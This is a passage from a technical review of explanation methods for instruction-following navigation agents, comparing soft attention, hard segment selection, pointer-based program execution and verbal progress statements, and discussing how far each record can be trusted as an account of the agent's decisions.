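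Several studies come close to testing what happens when only the attention to one segment of an instruction is changed. Li and colleagues changed attention to a whole instruction. *VLA-Trace* (2026) describes a procedure that blocks attention from the action positions to all the instruction tokens, and a small change to the mask would limit the block to one segment. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) estimates the effect of replacing each attention layer's output with its output under altered conditions, which could show where in a model a segment has its influence. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) compares success at grasping with the attention on words that distinguish one instruction from another, but notes that this does not test the effect of changing attention alone. Training an agent to attend to the current segment, as in *GuidedNav*, also changes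 many other parts of the agent.

Changing one attention weight without changing the others is hard because the weights must add up to one. Suppose the weights on four segments are 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Removing the second and rescaling the others, as Serrano and Smith did with text classifiers, gives 0.25, 0, 0.5 and 0.25. If the agent then skips to the third sub-goal, it may have done so because it lost the second segment or because the weight on the third rose from 0.2 to 0.5. Researchers could avoid this ambiguity by moving the 0.6 to a token that carries no information about the route. They could also check whether the disturbance alone causes mistakes by removing 0.6 from a segment the agent has already completed, at a step where that segment has at least that much weight.

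Information from a segment of the instruction may also reach the agent through its memory or the image tokens, so researchers could change the segment's weight at one step, then at all earlier steps too, and finally block the image tokens from reading the segment as well. The first change that made the agent miss the turn would show how the segment was influencing the decision.

The location matters too, because if the only way out of the bedroom is to the right, the agent will turn right whatever happens to its attention. To find suitable junctions, researchers could first delete "turn right" from the instruction and keep only the cases in which the agent then goes the wrong way. They could check which sub-goal each move belongs to using the segment annotations of Hong and colleagues.

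Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested explanations based on saliency maps of Atari game screens. In Breakout, the maps had highlighted tunnels through the wall of bricks, and a popular interpretation was that agents learn to aim for them. When the researchers mirrored the layout of the bricks, the highlighting around the tunnel did not carry over to its new position. They recommend using saliency maps to suggest explanations and then testing those explanations with experiments.

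In the navigation experiment, if the agent missed the turn but went on to look for the office, that would be good evidence that the attention weight controlled that sub-goal. If the agent turned right anyway, that would show that the weight was unnecessary at that step, although the words might still have reached the agent another way. If the agent began to wander or stopped at once, the change had probably disrupted the model in general, and the result would provide little evidence about the turn.

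## Agents designed to follow one segment at a time

Some agents receive only one segment of their instruction at each step. A list of segment numbers, such as 1, 1, 2, 3, records which segment the agent received at each step, so readers don't have to infer it from attention weights. Researchers built these agents mainly to improve performance, but the design also avoids some objections to using soft attention as an explanation. How many it avoids depends on what other input the agent receives and how it decides to move to the next segment.

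### The shifting module

Hong and colleagues split instructions with a program that usually starts a new segment at the main verb of a sentence, or at another verb joined to it by a word such as "and". It merges very short pieces and bare actions such as "go straight" into a neighbouring segment.

At step $t$, the agent applies ordinary soft attention only to the words of the selected segment $i$, so every word outside that segment has a weight of exactly zero.

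A shifting module then estimates whether the agent's next action will complete the segment. It combines the agent's state $h_t$, the image features $v^a_t$ of the chosen direction and the segment's summary $\hat{x}_i$, and uses the result to filter the agent's memory $m_t$:

$$h^c_t = \sigma\big(W_{c1}[W_{c0}h_t;\, v^a_t;\, \hat{x}_i]\big) \odot \tanh(m_t)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. The probability of shifting is

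$$p^s_t = \sigma\big(W_{c2}[W_{c3}e_t;\, h^c_t]\big)$$

where $e_t$ encodes how many segments are left. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the agent moves on to the next segment. Like state attention, the module can only move forward, and it moves at most one segment per step.

Including $e_t$ gives the module a prior on when to shift, before any evidence from the scene, so a shift does not prove that the agent recognised the end of a sub-goal.

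Hong and colleagues trained the module on their segment annotations. The correct answer was to shift if the agent was within half a metre of the end of the segment's path. During training the agent chose its own moves, but the annotations controlled the shifts, so the agent never practised continuing after a wrong shift.

### Results in four agents

Hong and colleagues added the module to four existing agents. Seq2Seq is the first R2R agent, and Back-Translation is an agent trained partly by reinforcement learning. In the self-monitoring agent they had to remove the progress monitor, which needs attention weights over the whole instruction. They also tested the agents on R4R, a dataset of longer routes that each join two R2R routes. Path similarity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the agent kept to the correct path. Each cell shows the result without the module and then with it,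 in unfamiliar buildings:

| Agent | R2R success (%) | R2R path similarity | R4R success (%) | R4R path similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 21.8 → 22.9 | 0.57 → 0.58 | 22.3 → 21.2 | 0.43 → 0.42 |
| Speaker-Follower | 29.8 → 34.7 | 0.54 → 0.59 | 27.4 → 26.4 | 0.41 → 0.41 |
| Self-monitoring | 40.7 → 42.4 | 0.58 → 0.61 | 25.8 → 27.4 | 0.41 → 0.42 |
| Back-Translation | 46.6 → 46.7 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 31.2 → 21.5 | 0.39 → 0.48 |

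Only Speaker-Follower improved clearly on R2R. The test has about 2,349 instructions, so a difference of one or two points could be chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that shifting disturbed the reinforcement learning of the Back-Translation agent, which could stray far from the correct path during training. On R4R, with the module, this agent kept closer to the path but reached the goal much less often. One reason they give is that the first of the two joined routes usually ends with an instruction to stop, although the agent has to keep going.

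The module also shifted too rarely. In the self-monitoring agent, 76 per cent of its shifts were correct, but it made only 19 per cent of the shifts it should have made. It shifted 1,493 times in all, or about 0.64 times per instruction if each instruction was run once, while an instruction with 3.6 segments needs 2.6 shifts. The agent still succeeded 42.4 per cent of the time, so many successful runs probably ended before it had received the last segment. In those runs, the record would show an early sub-goal when the agent was already close to its destination.

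Part of the problem may be that Hong and colleagues merged segments covering a single viewpoint in the training data but not in the test data. The agent therefore needed more shifts in testing than it had learned to make.

They also grouped similar segments and measured how far the agent was from the end of each segment when it shifted to the next. The average distance ranged from 2.2 metres for segments like "head down the stair" to 7.4 metres for segments about walking into a room described by its contents. At the usual spacing of viewpoints, the record was off by about one viewpoint for the easiest segments and three for the hardest.

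An agent can fail a route even when the record of its segments is correct. One instruction was to go down a hall, turn left towards a bar, turn right into a kitchen and stop by the fridge. The self-monitoring agent completed this route without the module. When the module was added, the agent shifted at all the right moments but overlooked the fridge and stopped almost four metres from the target.

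### Selecting one instruction in household tasks

Nguyen, Suganuma and Okatani (2021), in *Look Wide and Interpret Twice*, made the choice of segment explicit for ALFRED, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a chilled lettuce on a counter. Each task has a goal statement and a list of separately written instructions, so the agent does not need a parser to divide the text. The demonstrations average 50 actions, and the dataset records which actions belong to which instruction.

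The agent stores the number of its current instruction, $m_t$. Nguyen and colleagues added an artificial action called COMPLETE to the end of each instruction's demonstration, and the agent learned to predict it along with the real actions:

$$m_t = \begin{cases} m_{t-1}+1 & \text{if the last predicted action was COMPLETE}\\ m_{t-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An encoder processes each instruction separately, so the selected vector contains nothing from the others. This solves the mixing problem, but the rest of the text can still influence the agent in two ways. The network that chooses actions keeps its state when the instruction number advances, so the state can retain information from earlier instructions. That state is also initialized from the goal statement, so the agent may have information about where the lettuce has to end up before it receives the relevant instruction.

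A version of the agent with soft attention over all the instructions completed 2.8 per cent of tasks in familiar rooms and 0.5 per cent in unfamiliar ones. Selecting one instruction at a time raised these figures to 12.9 and 2.9 per cent. The complete agent, which also had more camera views and an extra stage for interpreting the instruction, reached 33.7 and 9.7 per cent.

Selection had a much larger effect on ALFRED than on R2R. ALFRED tasks are longer, which gives an agent more opportunities to lose track of which instruction it is on. But the version with selection also learned where each instruction ends, so its advantage did not necessarily come from hiding the other instructions.

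### Encouraging a single peak

He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *MLANet*, object that an agent with a hard switch cannot see the rest of its instruction or recover from failed steps. Their agent for continuous navigation uses soft attention over segments, with an added penalty that favours a single peak. If $k^*$ is the segment with the largest weight, the target weight for segment $k$ is

$$\beta_{t,k} = \frac{\exp\big(-(k-k^*)^2/2\sigma^2\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(-(j-k^*)^2/2\sigma^2\big)}$$

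Here $\sigma$ sets the width of the peak, and the best version used 0.6. The penalty is the average squared difference between the actual weights and this target.

Suppose an agent should be on the second of three segments, but its weights are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The largest weight is on the first segment, so the target is about 0.80, 0.20 and 0.00, and the penalty pushes attention further towards the wrong segment. Unlike the penalty in *GuidedNav*, it does not use segment labels, so it sharpens the attention map without directly making it more accurate. Errors in the agent's actions during training could still move the largest weight to a better segment.

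He et al. show a successful route on which the agent attended to three segments in order, and to only one segment at almost every step. They attribute this focus to the penalty, so it is weak evidence that the agent clearly represented its current sub-goal.

They also show two failures. In one, attention oscillated between segments of an instruction that mentioned a "lit chandelier", an unusual object. In the other, attention stayed on "and enter the house" for the whole path, most of which ran along a very long hallway. The second attention map is very sharp, and a reader could easily mistake it for steady concentration on a long sub-goal.

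The segment map also leaves out a second attention mechanism, which covers every word of the instruction. The agent combines the results of both mechanisms before acting, so a word from any segment can influence the action even when the map shows a single peak on a different segment.

Adding the penalty raised the success rate in unfamiliar buildings from 20 to 23 per cent for agents without the additional training that took the best agent to 38 per cent. With a wider peak ($\sigma = 0.8$) the rate was 19.8 per cent, so the benefit depended on the peak's width. The improvement is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because He and colleagues also selected their models on the same unfamiliar buildings.

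### Instructions with loops and conditions

In R2R, an agent that always moves forward through the text is usually right. Brooks, Rajendran and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning of Implicit and Explicit Control Flow in Instructions*, studied tasks where this would fail. One set of tasks, inspired by Minecraft, uses short programs like this one:

1. while more iron than gold
2. mine iron
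3. endwhile
4. if more merchants than iron
5. inspect iron
6. sell gold
7. else
8. mine wood
9. endif

In their example, the agent has to mine iron twice before the amounts are equal. It then inspects iron, sells gold, and must skip line 8. A correct record could begin 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1, 4, 5, 6. On an attention map, this would look as if the agent had repeatedly lost its place and then missed a segment.

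The agent keeps a pointer to one line, and its policy chooses an action using only the current observation and that line. Each line has its own vector, which contains no information from the other lines. A separate network reads all the lines and moves the pointer, and a gate can hold the pointer still until the current task is finished.

The agent chooses a destination by checking the next line, then the previous line, then the line two ahead, then the line two back, and so on. It accepts each line with some probability, and the pointer moves to the first line accepted. If the first three probabilities are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.90, the chance of jumping two lines ahead is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90, or 84 per cent. These probabilities depend on the content of the lines, not their distance, so the agent can learn to look for "endif" and make longer jumps than it made in training.

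Brooks and colleagues trained their agents on programs of up to 10 lines and tested them on programs of 11 to 50. Their agent did better than all the alternatives, though its performance fell as programs got longer. Success is better evidence of execution order here than in R2R, because the episode ends without a reward if the agent mines or sells something out of order.

One of the alternative agents shows that a pointer can select exactly one line at every step without explaining what the agent does. This agent could also move its pointer any distance, but it lacked the network that reads the surrounding lines. It eventually stopped controlling the pointer, ignored the instruction and learned which tasks were generally likely.

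Another alternative agent had no pointer and tracked its place in the program using recurrent memory. It did about as well as the main agent on programs with one long block to skip, but failed on longer programs that combined several loops and conditions. An agent can therefore track order to some extent without leaving a visible record of it.

### Progress stated in words

Several recent agents describe their progress in a sentence. *Progress-Think* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to write out, from the current and earlier images, the part of the instruction that the agent has probably completed. A second model chooses actions using this statement, the images and the full instruction.

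There were no labels for correct statements, so the researchers trained the first model to match the beginning of the instruction, with a penalty if its estimate of progress went down. If $\hat{k}_i$ and $\hat{k}_j$ are the estimated numbers of completed words at an earlier step $i$ and a later step $j$, the penalty is

$$\max(0,\ \hat{k}_i - \hat{k}_j)$$

If an agent's estimate of its progress drops from 12 words to 9, the penalty is 3. A steady rise in the estimates is therefore partly a product of training, like the diagonal that state attention produces. The penalty also discourages an agent from lowering its estimate when it discovers that it entered the wrong room.

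Later training rewards correct actions, the correct format, and any statement no longer than the instruction. An agent that wrote "turn left" at every step would get the full reward for length. The reward for actions may favour useful statements, but a statement can be useful to the second model without being true.

The agent reached a success rate of 60.1 per cent on R2R-CE. In quicker experiments, stating progress in words gave 43.8 per cent, compared with 33.4 per cent for stating it as a percentage of the route. This suggests the statements in words contain helpful information. The evidence that they are accurate consists of examples from two scenes.

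In *AwareVLN* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a single model decides at each step whether to act or to write a short assessment. The assessment describes the scene, lists the completed parts of the instruction and gives a plan. The model takes its latest assessment as input when choosing later actions. It is meant to write one when it completes a sub-goal, leaves the route or is about to stop in the wrong place. The agent succeeded in 65.4 per cent of R2R-CE episodes.

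Another model, Qwen-VL-Max, wrote the assessments used for training. It received images from the whole episode before explaining any one moment, and for wrong turns it also received images showing how the agent later got back on course. The navigating model therefore learned to imitate explanations written with hindsight, which are likely to be plausible whether or not they match its own reasons for acting. Guo and colleagues identified completed sub-goals mainly from changes of room, so a segment such as "walk past the couch" could end in the middle of a room without producing an example.

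*Aux-Think* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether such statements are faithful. It compares agents that act directly, agents that reason in words before acting, and agents that act first and explain afterwards. Both kinds of reasoning lowered the success rate. In one example, an agent wrote that it had not yet crossed the room, then wrongly moved forward, which is consistent with the statement having caused the move.

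Their own agent learned from written reasoning but acts without producing any. It can still write an explanation if prompted, and in one example it chose the right action but gave only a moderately good explanation. An explanation produced separately from an action can therefore be wrong about why the agent acted. If the agent writes the explanation after acting, the explanation also cannot have caused the action.

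*AdaNav* also reports that reasoning at fixed steps often makes navigation worse, and has the agent reason only when it is uncertain. In none of these comparisons is a statement edited while the images and instruction stay the same. If changing "you have passed the kitchen" to "you have not reached the kitchen" sent the agent back to look for the kitchen, that would be good evidence that it was using the statement. No published study appears to have run such a test.

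### Comparing the records as explanations

The main difference between these designs is how much text can reach the action without appearing in the record:

| Design | What the record shows | How other parts of the text can reach the action | Can the record move back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Selected segment | Mixing in the encoder, memory | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Selected instruction | Memory, goal statement | No |
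| He and colleagues | Weights on segments | Attention to every word, memory | Yes |
| Brooks and colleagues, Minecraft tasks | Selected line | Only by moving the pointer | Yes |
| *Progress-Think* | Statement of completed text | Full instruction | Yes, but training discourages it |
| *AwareVLN* | Occasional assessment | Full instruction | Yes |

Hard selection is most useful for ruling out causes. Suppose an agent turns left while its selected segment is "go up the stairs" and the next is "turn left". If the agent has not received the next segment in any form, those words cannot have caused the turn. With soft attention, they could have caused it even if "turn left" had a weight of only 0.05.

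This argument needs some care for the agents of Hong and colleagues, because the encoder reads the whole instruction, from left to right, before the program splits it. The vectors of the selected segment can therefore contain information from earlier segments but not from later ones. A later segment could still influence the agent if the agent's starting state came from the end of the encoded instruction, as in many encoder-decoder agents.

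Ruling out other segments does not show that the agent used the selected one. An agent may climb the stairs, for example, because there is nowhere else to go. An explicit pointer makes this easier to test than soft attention, because a researcher can set it to a different segment without redistributing weights. If the agent still makes the same move, the original segment was probably not responsible for it.

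A shift to the next segment does not show that the agent completed the previous one. Huang and colleagues note that some navigation systems force a landmark pointer to advance if it has not moved for a set number of steps. Such a pointer could reach the end of the instruction while the agent walked in circles.

Mistakes last longer with hard selection. Soft attention can return to an earlier segment at the next step, but an agent that shifts too early under the scheme of Hong and colleagues can't return to the segment it left. About a quarter of the self-monitoring agent's shifts were wrong. If errors at this rate were independent, an agent making three shifts would get all of them right only 43 per cent of the time.

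Huang and colleagues avoid permanent shifts by fading out the parts of the instruction that match the path so far. When their agent backtracks, it removes the detour from that path and re-estimates its progress. They tested this by forcing some wrong moves, which lowered the success rate by 0.9 points, compared with 1.9 points without the fading. This small difference is consistent with the idea that a reversible record helps an agent recover.

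Hard selection also makes an agent more dependent on how the instruction was split. If a parser puts "stop" in one segment and "once you pass the counter" in the next, the agent has to decide whether to stop without access to the second phrase. It also cannot use a landmark in the next segment to choose between two directions.

Programs can split the same instruction into different segments. He and colleagues found that their program produced an average of 4.20 segments per instruction, compared with 3.72 for the program of Hong and colleagues. In one case, their program separated "turn left" from the walk that followed, while Hong's kept them together. Agents had similar success rates with the two programs, 22.8 per cent with He's and 21.9 per cent with Hong's. But an agent that turned left and did not walk on would have completed a segment as divided by He's program, but not as divided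 by Hong's.
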